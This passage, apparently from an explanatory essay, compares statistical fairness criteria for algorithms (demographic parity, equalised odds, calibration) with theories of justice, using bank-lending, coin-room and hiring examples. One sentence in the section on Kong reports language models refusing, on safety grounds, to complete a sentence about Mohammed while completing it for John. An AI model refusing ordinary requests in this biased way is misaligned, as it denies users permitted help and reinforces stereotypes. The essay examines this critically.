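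They also use the distinction to explain the proofs that the criteria conflict. Formal and substantive equality are different values, so it is unsurprising that their metrics cannot all be met. This explanation works for the conflict between demographic parity and calibration, but less well for the COMPAS dispute. Equalised odds groups people by whether they actually repay or reoffend, regardless of why, so in that respect it is as formal as calibration. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguably disagreeing about how to check a tool's accuracy, and neither was asking the courts to make up for unequal chances earlier in life.

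A different scheme appears in the 2023 textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, sets out its three views of equality of opportunity:

- The narrow view is that similarly qualified people should have similar chances now. It goes with calibration.
- The broad view is that people of equal ability and ambition should be able to realise their potential equally well. It resembles Rawls's principle and goes with demographic parity, though the textbook says that it mainly concerns institutions such as education and not the design of models.
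- The middle view, which the textbook endorses, is that decision-makers should discount differences in qualification that come from past injustice. It goes with equal error rates.

Hardt, who helped to introduce equalised odds, later connected Rawls with the criterion he had criticised in 2016. Pairing the middle view with equal error rates is hard to accept. Equalised odds treats an applicant whom discrimination has left unable to repay like any other defaulter, and a bank can refuse all defaulters and still satisfy the criterion. Kong interprets the middle view as a demand to share burdens equally, and uses high error rates as a proxy for the burdens of a disadvantaged group. This interpretation fits equalised odds better, but sharing burdens is a different idea from correcting qualifications.

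Calibration is a poor guide even to formal equality. In the bank example from the earlier sections, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. The bank could give everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, and these scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off at 0.5, the bank would lend to everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B, including the 40% who would repay. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that fairness does not require calibration.

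### Luck, choice and the base rates

Luck egalitarians think Rawls stopped too early, because native talent is also a matter of luck. Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck, such as being struck by lightning, from option luck, which is how a gamble turns out for someone who chose to take it. On this view, only brute luck calls for correction. His successors accepted something like this distinction but disagreed about what should be equalized. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) quotes a summary by Roemer, according to which Dworkin proposed resources, including talents and handicaps, Richard Arneson proposed opportunity for welfare, and G. A. Cohen proposed "access to advantage".

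Error rates do not measure what egalitarian theories ask for. Two people may have the same chance of getting a loan, but one may need it to buy a wheelchair. For Dworkin, that person already has fewer resources, whatever the bank decides.

Unequal base rates make the mismatch more serious. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) refers to growing evidence that algorithms predict bad outcomes, such as reoffending or falling behind on a loan, far more often for members of disadvantaged groups. He adds that the predictions may be equally accurate for each group. A luck egalitarian would want to know why the outcomes differ.

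In the bank example, the base rates differ by 20 percentage points. Suppose that 15 of these points arise because families in group B have less savings to fall back on when someone is ill, and the other 5 because more people in group B knowingly took a risk. A bank that predicted perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, but its approval rates would still differ by 20 points, including the 15 due to bad luck. Demographic parity would require the bank to remove the whole gap, even the part that comes from choice. A luck egalitarian who regarded approvals as the good to distribute would want a gap of 5 points, say 60% and 55%. Neither criterion requires that gap, because neither takes into account why the base rates differ.

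Hertweck and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to this example. One person may be more reckless than another, but if a whole group is more reckless, something probably made it so. They write that if two groups have the same potential at birth, it seems improbable that one would justly contain more people who make a certain kind of choice. If so, the remaining 5 points are also bad luck, and a luck egalitarian should want equal approval rates after all.

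They answer with two cases in which life's bias does not seem unjust. In the first, reading bedtime stories to children, which may raise IQ, is more common in some cultures, and some philosophers hold that it is never unjust. In the second, a genetic disease is more common in one population, so a health service spends more on detecting and treating it there. But accepting the first case requires giving up luck egalitarianism, and in the second the groups are unequal at birth. Neither shows that two groups with equal potential could end up unequal through choice alone. A luck egalitarian who thinks that groups start out equal therefore has a reasonable argument for demographic parity, but it covers only the comparison between groups. A bank could approve the 50 applicants with the richest parents in each group, which would satisfy demographic parity while rewarding brute luck within both.

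How a bank reaches equal rates matters too. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) uses an egalitarian framework to examine the separate group thresholds and randomised decisions in Hardt and colleagues' repair method. When the bank withdrew one in six of group A's approvals by lottery, an average of eight people who would have repaid lost their loans through no fault of their own. A luck egalitarian who supports the repair has to explain why equal rates justify this new bad luck.

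### When would justice require demographic parity?

Hertweck and colleagues make the most careful attempt to state when a decision-maker should use demographic parity. They begin by extracting a rule from a 2016 framework by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The rule is to use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal abilities but measurement bias makes them look unequal. For example, an employer might know that two groups are equally good at selling but that a standardised test underrates one of them.

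This rule offers no help when the abilities themselves differ because of injustice. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from Binns in which women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which is measurement bias. Or more women may be single parents, who find repayment harder, which is life's bias. In neither case are the women responsible for the difference. If this is a reason to correct for the first kind of bias, it seems to be a reason to correct for the second as well. The extended rule is:

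Demographic parity is appropriate if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them differ.

Applying the rule requires a theory of justice, because "unjust" means different things in different theories. Rawls, unlike luck egalitarians, accepts inequalities that reflect native endowments if his other conditions are met. Hertweck and colleagues think that much of the inequality in the United States today is unjust under both theories.

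They then argue that the rule fails in both directions. Their first counterexample involves a painful congenital disorder that shortens life. Every child has the same underlying risk, but pollution raises it, and discrimination has left many mothers in a "green" group too poor to move away from chemical factories. Treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines, and a test predicts perfectly which fetuses need it. Suppose the disorder affects 10 in 1,000 green pregnancies and 5 in 1,000 "orange" ones. The conditions of the rule hold, so under the rule doctors should treat both groups at the same rate. To do that, they would have to leave five green children ill or give five healthy orange children migraines. Either change would benefit nobody and give somebody a complaint.

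The second counterexample involves rescue drones in a flood. The drones save more people per flight in the crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. A system that maximises lives saved makes an orange person perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that no injustice led the groups to live where they do, and that people's preferences for city or suburb may even be innate. They still think fairness calls for equal chances of rescue, because everyone needs saving equally and nobody should die because they live in a less crowded area. They admit this example is less robust than the first, and they would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

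The first example depends on a treatment that harms people who don't need it. Hertweck and colleagues answer the objection that most goods are not like this by arguing that many are. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends returns to prison with a worse record. The example is also relevant to lending, since a default can damage the borrower's credit. But no real bank predicts perfectly, so some people in both groups would have a complaint whatever the bank did.

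Both cases suggest that the origin of a difference between groups is the wrong thing to look at, or at least not enough. Only the sick fetuses need treatment, while everyone in the flood needs rescue. Both cases seem to depend on who has a claim to the good, and a history of injustice matters only when it changes who has that claim. Hertweck and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend studying how predictions distribute benefits and harms.

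### Is inequality between groups bad in itself?

Parfit used the term "deontic egalitarianism" for the view that inequality matters when it comes from unjust treatment. A rule that looks for injustice behind a difference has this form. In a 2023 article, the philosopher Sune Holm interprets criteria such as equal error rates in this way. He treats algorithmic fairness as a question of how to distribute classifications between groups, and uses the deontic reading to answer the objection that equalising them can mean levelling down.

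Deontic egalitarianism does not support requiring equal rates in every case. The bank's true positive rates were 80% in group A and 60% in group B. If the bank has poor data on group B because it used to turn its members away, a deontic egalitarian can object to the gap. If group B contains more people who started a business last year and have no accounts to show, the same gap may involve no wrong. On this view, a violation of the criterion would be only a reason to investigate.

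Holm discusses a challenge to the deontic reading and proposes a revision. The philosopher Martin O'Neill, whom Holm cites, argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008) that the most plausible kinds of egalitarianism do not fit neatly on either side of Parfit's divide. He also argues that egalitarians cannot say whom to compare until they have explained how inequality is bad in the case at hand. Statistical criteria require choosing the groups before giving that explanation.

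### What equal rates leave out

Anderson's objection to inequality has little to do with how much each person gets. In the 1999 article that Fish and Stark quote, she says egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community where "people stand in relations of equality to others". She later wrote, in a line that Cerbone quotes, that justice is "fundamentally a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern".

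Kong describes three hierarchies that Anderson opposes. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions routinely give some groups' interests less weight. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to others who do not have to answer to them. The bank could satisfy equalised odds and still contribute to all three. It might advertise with insulting stereotypes, design its loans around the needs of group A, and refuse to explain its decisions.

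Equal rates are still relevant to standing, though. Kong's own example is face recognition software that often fails on black women, which she takes as a sign that their interests counted for less. An engineer would discover the failure by comparing error rates. Relational egalitarians can use the criteria as evidence about standing without treating equal rates as their ultimate goal.

Fish and Stark built a small model of a hiring market to show that equal treatment can go together with an unequal relationship. A firm needs a worker, a candidate needs a job, and each has a utility of −1 if the need goes unmet. The firm makes an offer w between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the utilities are

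$$u_{\text{firm}} = 2 - w \qquad u_{\text{candidate}} = w - 1$$

An offer of 1.5 gives the candidate and the firm a utility of 0.5 each. A candidate who accepts an offer below 1 has a job but negative utility. A candidate who refuses gets whatever the rest of the market pays, and the firm fills the post at the market price.

Suppose both sides believe no other firm would pay this candidate more than 0.5, and the firm expects to pay at least as much to anyone else. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, leaving the firm with 1.5 and the candidate with −0.5. Another firm might have paid 1.5, but because the candidate never refuses, neither side finds out. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts them. If both sides had believed the market would pay 1.5, the firm would have offered that,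 and each side would have ended up with 0.5.

Fish and Stark call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" to someone whose utility is zero or less when another equilibrium would give both sides more than zero. In their example, a firm offers 0 to every candidate, and all the candidates are equally productive. Each candidate has a utility of −1, though an offer of 1.5 to everyone would also be an equilibrium. The firm satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds because everybody gets the same offer, and it satisfies a condition close to calibration because everybody is equally productive. The firm need not dislike any group or exploit a real difference in productivity, the two kinds of discrimination that economists usually study.

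The same offers are harmless if candidates know they can earn 1.5 elsewhere, because they will refuse the low offer and take the better job. A criterion calculated only from the firm's offers gives the same result in both situations, so Fish and Stark conclude that unfairness must be a property of the whole market, including what people believe about it.

That conclusion is sound, but the model gives less support to relational equality than Fish and Stark suggest. The candidates' complaint is that they have too little, and it would be just as strong if there were only one candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such non-comparative complaints from comparative ones. A sufficientarian could make this complaint without mentioning relationships. Fish and Stark accept that a rule maximising the smaller share of the surplus would force an even split and remove the unfairness.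 They expect the two approaches to diverge in richer models, where people disagree about each other's interests or can change the rules of the game, which they leave for future work.

Strangely, their definition also makes an outcome blatantly unfair when a firm correctly believes that a candidate's alternatives are poor and pays the low market wage. This is because in another equilibrium the firm wrongly thinks the alternatives are good and pays more. Fish and Stark answer that nobody has to recommend that firms deceive themselves, and that the remedy may be to change the market. By contrast, no outcome is blatantly unfair if a firm has only a few jobs to give and no other employer exists, because one candidate can gain only if another loses. They call this the natural setting for group fairness. The employment agency with too few places on its support programmes is in much the same position,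 so the criteria have some use there even on Fish and Stark's account.

### Kong's combined foundation

Kong proposes that fairness in machine learning should rest on both distributive and relational equality. Allocative harms are about who gets what, as when a job site shows employers more men than women. Representational harms are about how a system portrays people, as with the stereotypes in word embeddings that Binns discussed. For example, translation software has turned a Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor", and the corresponding sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse". In Kong's view, this reinforces a hierarchy even if most doctors are men.

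Kong gives two reasons against treating respect as another good to distribute equally. The first, which she takes from Anderson, is that esteem and standing exist between people and cannot be divided among them. The second is that respect should be equal because people are moral equals, which is already the relational principle.

Kong's examples of failed technical fixes vary in strength. Suppose an image generator usually draws poor South Asian women when asked for shoplifters. Replacing half of them with rich white men would balance the numbers, but it would misrepresent society and would not improve how the system portrays South Asian women. This example is a good argument against equal rates as a cure. In another example, language models refused to finish a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, citing safety, but finished the same sentence about John by sending him to Hawaii.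 Kong uses this to show that removing negative content can reinforce a stereotype. But comparing refusal rates between names would have exposed the problem, and equal rates would fairly describe what was missing.

Kong also rejects a purely relational foundation, which she attributes to the philosopher Zhang. She fears it would lead people to neglect lost jobs and income, much as some Marxists treated racism and sexism as by-products of class. Her argument gives developers reasons to care about both kinds of harm, but it does not settle whether a bank should equalise approval rates or error rates, because either could count as distributing opportunities equally unless we specify what borrowers have a claim to.

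The table lists the assumptions needed before satisfying a criterion could count as meeting each theory's requirements between two groups of borrowers. For Rawls and the luck egalitarians, one must also assume that their theories apply to the distribution of access to loans.

| Theory | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal equality of opportunity | The groups are equally qualified, and the bank picks the best qualified in each | Repayment is the only relevant qualification, and equal average treatment of the qualified is enough | Scores use all the relevant information about each person, and one cut-off applies to everyone |
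| Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | Talent and willingness are equally common in each group, the bank selects by them, and its loans shape life prospects | Repayment depends on talent and willingness and not on class of birth, and the bank's errors shape life prospects | Scores reflect talent and willingness and not class of birth, and lenders treat equal scores alike |
| Luck egalitarianism | The whole difference in base rates comes from brute luck, and the bank does not reward brute luck within groups | Differences in repayment come only from choice | Differences in scores come only from choice, and lenders treat equal scores alike |
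| Relational egalitarianism | Unequal approval would stigmatise or subordinate a group, and everyone has enough to live as an equal | Unequal errors would show disregard for a group, and applicants can challenge decisions | Misleading scores would show disregard for a group, and low scores carry no stigma |

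## Do error rates and calibration distribute anything?

The attempts to match the criteria with a theory of justice all treat something in the formulas as a good to be distributed, whether a loan, an approval rate or an error rate. A loan is clearly a good, but an error rate or a calibrated score may not be. On one view, error rates and calibration are standards for predictions or procedures, and distributive justice applies only when someone decides what to do with a prediction.

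### An equal chance of a correct prediction

Kuppler and colleagues distinguish predicting who will stay out of work from choosing a rule for allocating the employment agency's places. They argue that theories of justice apply to the rule, and that the prediction should describe the world as it is, including its injustices, so that the rule can correct them.

This separation explains why they object to demographic parity. Suppose the agency has 100 places, and 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men will still be out of work in six months, partly because employers discriminate against women. If the agency predicts perfectly and allocates by need, it gives 60 places to women and 40 to men. Under demographic parity it must give 50 to each, so ten women who need help lose their places to ten men who would have found work anyway. Kuppler and colleagues think demographic parity is useful only where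 responsibility matters, as luck egalitarians believe it does.

They propose that everyone should have the same chance of a correct prediction. People may need or deserve different amounts of help, but nobody needs or deserves a higher risk that the agency will get their amount wrong. Equalised odds does not guarantee this. An agency could satisfy the criterion while misjudging 10% of the people who will find work and 40% of those who won't, as long as these rates were the same for men and women. It could also make more mistakes about left-handed people, who have nowhere else to go if the agency is the only source of support.

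Kuppler and colleagues conclude that meeting the usual criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for justice in allocation. They are right that it isn't sufficient, since a rule can be unjust even when its predictions are perfect. But the claim that it isn't necessary is too strong by their own standard, which gives everyone the same chance of a correct prediction, whatever their group and true outcome. Repayers then have the same chance in both groups, and so do defaulters, so the system satisfies equalised odds. It can still fail predictive parity. If a bank judged every applicant correctly with a probability of 80%, then 86% of approved applicants would repay in a group with a base rate of 60%, but only 73% in a group with a base rate of 40%.

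It is also unclear whether a correct prediction is a good in its own right. In 2021, Kuppler and colleagues asked which principle of distribution suited prediction errors, and chose strict egalitarianism. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), they reserved the word "justice" for the allocation rule and called equal errors "fairness". Either way, their argument works only if a correct prediction gets people what they should have. If the agency gave its places to relatives of its staff, nobody would have much reason to want equal accuracy in identifying the relatives. So the case for fair prediction depends partly on whether the decision is just, and predicting fairly and deciding justly are less separate tasks than Kuppler and colleagues suggest.

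### People, coins and rooms

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for a predictor that nobody could call unfair and checked which criteria it met. In his thought experiment, each person randomly receives a biased coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then enters room A or room B at random. The predictor uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

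Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The rooms still differ on ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considered.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
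| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct, among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct, among predictions of tails | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

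The predictor satisfies only calibration. It fails the other criteria because room A contains clearer cases. A coin labelled 0.125 is easier to predict than one labelled 0.4, and each rate in the table averages over everyone in the room, however far they are from the cut-off. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova concern groups with different base rates, so they cannot explain these failures.

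Hedden concluded that none of the ten criteria is necessary for a predictor to be fair. He meant fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, and he accepted that violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness.

One objection is that nothing is at stake here, so there can be no unfairness. Hedden replied that anyone who says this concedes that the predictor is fair, and that adding rewards need not change the verdict. Suppose everyone predicted to get heads wins a prize, so that 12 people win in room A and 10 in room B. Nobody has lost a prize because of their room. A luck egalitarian might still object that the prizes depend on which coin a person happened to receive, but that is a complaint about the prize rule and applies equally in both rooms.

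Another objection is that rooms are nothing like races. Hedden agreed that nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and that being in a room does not affect how a coin lands. But he needed only one case in which a fair predictor violates a criterion to show that the criterion is not always necessary for fairness. He also gave a version without coins, in which people scored by any calibrated tool for predicting reoffending, even one whose inputs reflect an unjust society, are sent to two rooms at random. The tool's error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

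The coin case also counts against requiring that everyone have an equal chance of a correct prediction. A person with a coin labelled 0.6 has a 40% chance of a wrong prediction, compared with 12.5% for a person with a coin labelled 0.125. Hedden's predictor is therefore unfair by the standard that Kuppler and colleagues proposed in 2021. But nobody could predict the first coin any better, so equalizing the chances would require making worse predictions about the second.

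Their 2022 paper describes the standard, which it calls "error fairness", as an aspiration. It suggests subtracting each person's true outcome from their score and measuring how much of the variation in these errors is explained by people's features. Hedden's predictor passes this test perfectly because the errors for each label average to zero. The test is therefore closer to calibration than to an equal chance of a correct prediction.

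### Can predictions from other people's data be fair?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, think Hedden's argument applies only to the rare predictions that use data about only one person. The label on a coin in his example describes that coin, and one can check it by tossing the coin many times. A tool like COMPAS has to rely on what similar defendants did, because a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to see what happens.

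One model sets a driver's insurance premium using only the driver's own record. Another also uses the records of people of the same age and sex, so the driver may pay more because those people drive recklessly. Some philosophers hold that using the second model fails to treat the driver as an individual, and that this is wrong unless something outweighs the objection, as when a doctor in an emergency uses statistics about a patient's race to choose a treatment.

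According to Viganò and colleagues, predictions about a person based on other people's data need a justification, and a group criterion may be part of it. Suppose such data raised the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60% to 80%. This might justify using the data, but perhaps only if the harm from mistaken predictions were proportionate across groups, which equalised odds might ensure.

Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion, if any, is necessary. Hedden's version without coins also poses a problem for their reply. A tool for predicting reoffending normally learns from data on thousands of other people, so by their account it needs a justification. But it is hard to believe that randomly assigning the people it assesses to two rooms could weaken that justification, even if the error rates then differed between the rooms. A defender of equal error rates has to explain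 why race differs from a random room, and can't do so by pointing to the source of the data.

### What unequal error rates can reveal

Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, rejected the comparison of false positive rates that ProPublica had used against COMPAS. One difficulty is that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a group has 100 defendants who would not reoffend, and a tool rates 40 of them as high-risk. If the police then arrest 100 more harmless members of the group, all of whom the tool rates as low-risk, the false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, even though nobody's rating has changed.

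According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long holds that fair treatment requires giving equal weight to the risk and cost of error for each group. Where the costs differ, the thresholds should differ too. If h is the harm of releasing someone who reoffends and c is the harm of detaining someone who would not, a court that wants to minimise expected harm detains a defendant with score s when

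$$s > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If needless detention is twice as harmful to poor defendants, perhaps because they lose their jobs, their threshold rises to 0.67. The resulting error rates will probably differ between rich and poor, but the court has counted everyone's losses equally. Setting thresholds this way is closer to a principle for distributing burdens than equalizing false positive rates is, because it accounts for how an error affects the person.

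In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defended a more modest use of error rates. She argued that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to treat people. She thought error rates were more relevant to treatment, and she looked at the balance between the two kinds of error. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants, but only about half the false negative rate for white defendants. One might infer that COMPAS's errors leaned toward caution for black defendants and toward leniency for white ones.

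Hellman treated a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. The ratio also depends on the base rates, so it does not directly measure how much weight a court gives to each kind of error. It can mislead even when base rates are equal. In the coin case, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor uses the same cut-off in both rooms. Hedden's argument does not refute Hellman's position, since he too accepts that the criteria may provide evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on facts that the rates leave out, such as how many clear cases each group contains.

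Hellman mainly proposed making tools more accurate rather than equalizing their error rates. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. A tool that took race into account could then use housing only where it was informative. Many developers assume that American law forbids this, but Hellman argued that the law is less of a barrier than they think.

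### Is calibration a demand of fairness?

Calibration is the only criterion that passes Hedden's test, but that does not show that fairness requires it. Hedden argued for calibration on the grounds that without it, the same score is evidence of different things in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He suspected that this argument supports only the looser version of calibration, since whether the score matches the actual rate is a matter of accuracy. If a bank's scores were ten points too high for everyone, they would be inaccurate but not unfair to either group.

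Even the looser version may matter only because of how people use scores. Suppose that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in group A but only 50% in group B. A bank that knows this can correct for it, so nobody has to end up worse off. If the bank doesn't know and approves everyone above 0.6, it holds group A to a higher standard than group B. Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz reach a similar conclusion in *Is Calibration a Fairness Requirement?* (2022). They compare different uses of predictions and argue that a lack of calibration between groups is discriminatory in some cases but not in others. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

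Calibration can also conflict with other ideas of fairness. In Hedden's variation of his case, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated predictor gives people a score of 0.1 or 0.3 according to their room. If the groups were races, it would triple a person's risk score purely because of race. Hedden said he would rather give up the idea that predictors must ignore group membership than give up calibration. Someone with the opposite intuition could agree that 0.3 is the best estimate and still think it unfair to act on it.

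Lily Hu, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, doubts that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. Suppose that in each of two races, 100 people have a score of 0.8 and 80 of them repay. Half of each 100 have savings, and 48 of those 50 repay, compared with 32 of the 50 without savings. The scores are calibrated by race, yet a score of 0.8 means a 96% chance of repayment for people with savings and a 64% chance for those without. An imperfect tool cannot be calibrated for every possible group, so defenders of calibration, like defenders of equal error rates, have to explain why some groups matter more than others.

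Calibration has little egalitarian content. It requires the same standard of evidence for every group, which a libertarian or a bank with no interest in equality could accept. It also carries existing inequality into the scores. If discrimination has reduced a group's repayment rate from 60% to 40%, its average calibrated score must fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The philosopher Benjamin Eva makes it a requirement in itself that average scores follow groups' actual rates in this way, because he thinks it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. But airports search everyone's bags although some passengers pose much less risk, and most people think that is fair. In a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the computational social scientist Sharad Goel called calibration generally desirable but said it provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

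### Can a prediction be unjust?

Fabian Beigang argued in a 2022 article that one criterion cannot settle whether an algorithmic decision is fair, because prediction and allocation raise separate problems that need separate solutions. A prediction is meant to be accurate, and in his view it is unfair if it contains systematic errors about a particular group. A decision allocates a good, so it is unfair if that allocation conflicts with distributive justice. Kuppler and colleagues hold a similar position, but Beigang keeps the comparison between groups.

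In 2023 Beigang proposed testing equalised odds and predictive parity on people from each group who match in every other respect. If the matched people also have the same base rate, the proofs no longer rule out meeting both criteria. But it is hard to decide what to match. If a bank refuses a black applicant who earns less than an approved white one, matching by income excludes that pair from the test, yet lower earnings may themselves be part of racial disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dispute about sex. If society steers men towards mathematics degrees and women away from them, it is doubtful that a hiring tool that rewards those degrees ignores sex.

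Seth Lazar and Jake Stone accept that predictions and decisions differ, but argue that justice applies to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. The unfairness is more serious when past injustice caused the difference, as when a bank has poor data on a group it used to turn away. Anyone who endorses the bank's model then helps to continue that injustice.

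Hedden's coin case does not refute this view, because the people in room B are not a disadvantaged group and nobody could improve the predictions about them. Lazar and Stone say their reasons for caring about unequal performance depend on social facts, "rather than being applicable in every logically possible world". Their condition about improvement also treats accuracy much like a good that advantaged groups can sometimes share without losing too much. But it does not require equal error rates. If a model is already as accurate for group B as anyone can reasonably make it, a remaining gap is not unfair on their account.

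One might answer that the injustice lies in the loans group B loses. But Hedden mentioned the idea that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them. In one of his examples, a woman at a Washington club in 1995 mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, a black man who was hosting a dinner there, for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. If most black men at the club were staff, her belief might have been well calibrated, but many people would still think it wronged him. The example therefore supports Lazar and Stone's claim that predictions can be unjust, but it doesn't support the idea that calibration is enough to make them fair.

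Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, puts much less weight on predictions. He argues that one must examine a system within the organisation that uses it, because its statistical properties have at best an unclear relation to what happens to people. Hedden's practical advice is similar. He compares the problem to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but cost poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt poor drivers, but he thinks it better to keep the charge simple and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government might leave an accurate predictor alone and address inequality through taxes, reparations or different decision thresholds. He accepts that it may be right to modify even a fair predictor when such measures are not feasible.

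### Hinsch's single criterion

Hinsch judges procedures by a single criterion, predictive value parity, which requires positive predictions to be right equally often in every group, and negative predictions likewise. Heidari and colleagues had tried to derive it from luck egalitarianism, whereas Hinsch bases it on equal risks of misclassification. He worries that if regulators accept either this criterion or equal error rates, companies will go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever suits their business.

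Hinsch's argument against error rates is about evidence. A false positive rate gives the risk of a mistake for people whose true outcome is negative, but a decision-maker who already knew the outcome would not need a prediction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that an estimate of probability should use all the available evidence. Once a tool has flagged someone, that result is evidence too, so the relevant risk is the share of flagged people whose true outcome is negative. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his own risk of being wrongly flagged, but security staff cannot be certain that he has none. Hinsch denies that they must always act on what passengers know about themselves.

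This choice changes which group the bank from the earlier sections treats unfairly. By Hinsch's criterion, the bank is unfair to group A, where a larger share of the refused applicants would have repaid. By equalised odds, it is unfair to the repayers in group B, who are refused twice as often as those in group A. Before the bank has decided anything, a random member of group A has a 12% chance of being a repayer whom it refuses, compared with 16% in group B. Hinsch rejects this last measure because it ignores the result of the prediction. That is a good reason when judging whether a particular refusal was correct, but it is less persuasive when judging the risks the bank's procedure imposes on people, since nobody has a result yet when the bank adopts the procedure.

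Hedden's coin example is also a problem for Hinsch. The predictor's predictions of heads are correct about 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so a procedure that seems perfectly fair violates Hinsch's criterion. Hinsch objects that equal error rates may be a coincidence, produced by unequal base rates and unequal predictive values, but equal predictive values can be a coincidence in the same way. In each group, 80% of the applicants the bank approves repay, although the groups' base rates and error rates differ.

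Hinsch adds two requirements of distributive justice to this criterion. The first is that the burdens on individuals be proportionate. A low credit score based on frequent house moves may harm someone on a low income far more than a well-paid professional, even if the score is equally reliable for both. The second is that the results be compatible with a just distribution across society. Hinsch thinks a shortage of women in senior management can be unjust even if every hiring procedure is fair, partly because managers' decisions affect people whose interests they may not share.

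Error rates matter to the second demand. If a hiring tool overlooks a larger share of the women who would make good executives than of the men who would, fewer women will become executives. Hinsch treats this as a question of distributive justice even when the tool's predictive values are equal for both groups. On his account, nobody is owed an equal error rate as such, but unequal error rates can help cause an unjust distribution of jobs.

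## If justice concerns individuals, why compare groups?

Most theories of distributive justice concern what individuals have. Distributive egalitarians want individuals to get equal shares of some good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025). Sufficientarians want each person to have enough. Rawls is a partial exception. He illustrated the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes and wrote of a "representative man" who is worst off. Later philosophers mostly dropped the social classes and discussed maximin as a rule about individuals. Group fairness criteria compare group averages, such as the approval rates of two groups of loan applicants. Hertweck and colleagues (2024) ask how theories about individuals relate to tests on groups.

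Two of their examples show that inequality between individuals can be small when inequality between groups is large, and vice versa. In one, a teacher marks the exams of students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives everyone in group 1 a B but, out of bias, gives everyone in group 2 a C. If group 2 is small, the grades in the class hardly vary. Suppose group 1 has 90 students and group 2 has 10, and a B is worth 3 points and a C is worth 2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.09. It would be 0.25 if half the class had each grade. An inspector who looked only at the variance might conclude that the teacher had treated the students almost equally, but the group averages are a whole grade apart.

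In the opposite case, a bank clerk decides every loan application by tossing a coin. Half of the people who would repay get a loan and half do not, so equally deserving people fare very differently. But the coin toss does not depend on group membership, so the clerk will come close to meeting demographic parity and equalised odds. Hertweck and colleagues add that this assumes many applicants in each group. If each group had ten applicants, about a third of the groups would have an approval rate of 30% or less, or of 70% or more, by chance.

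### Shortfalls from an ideal

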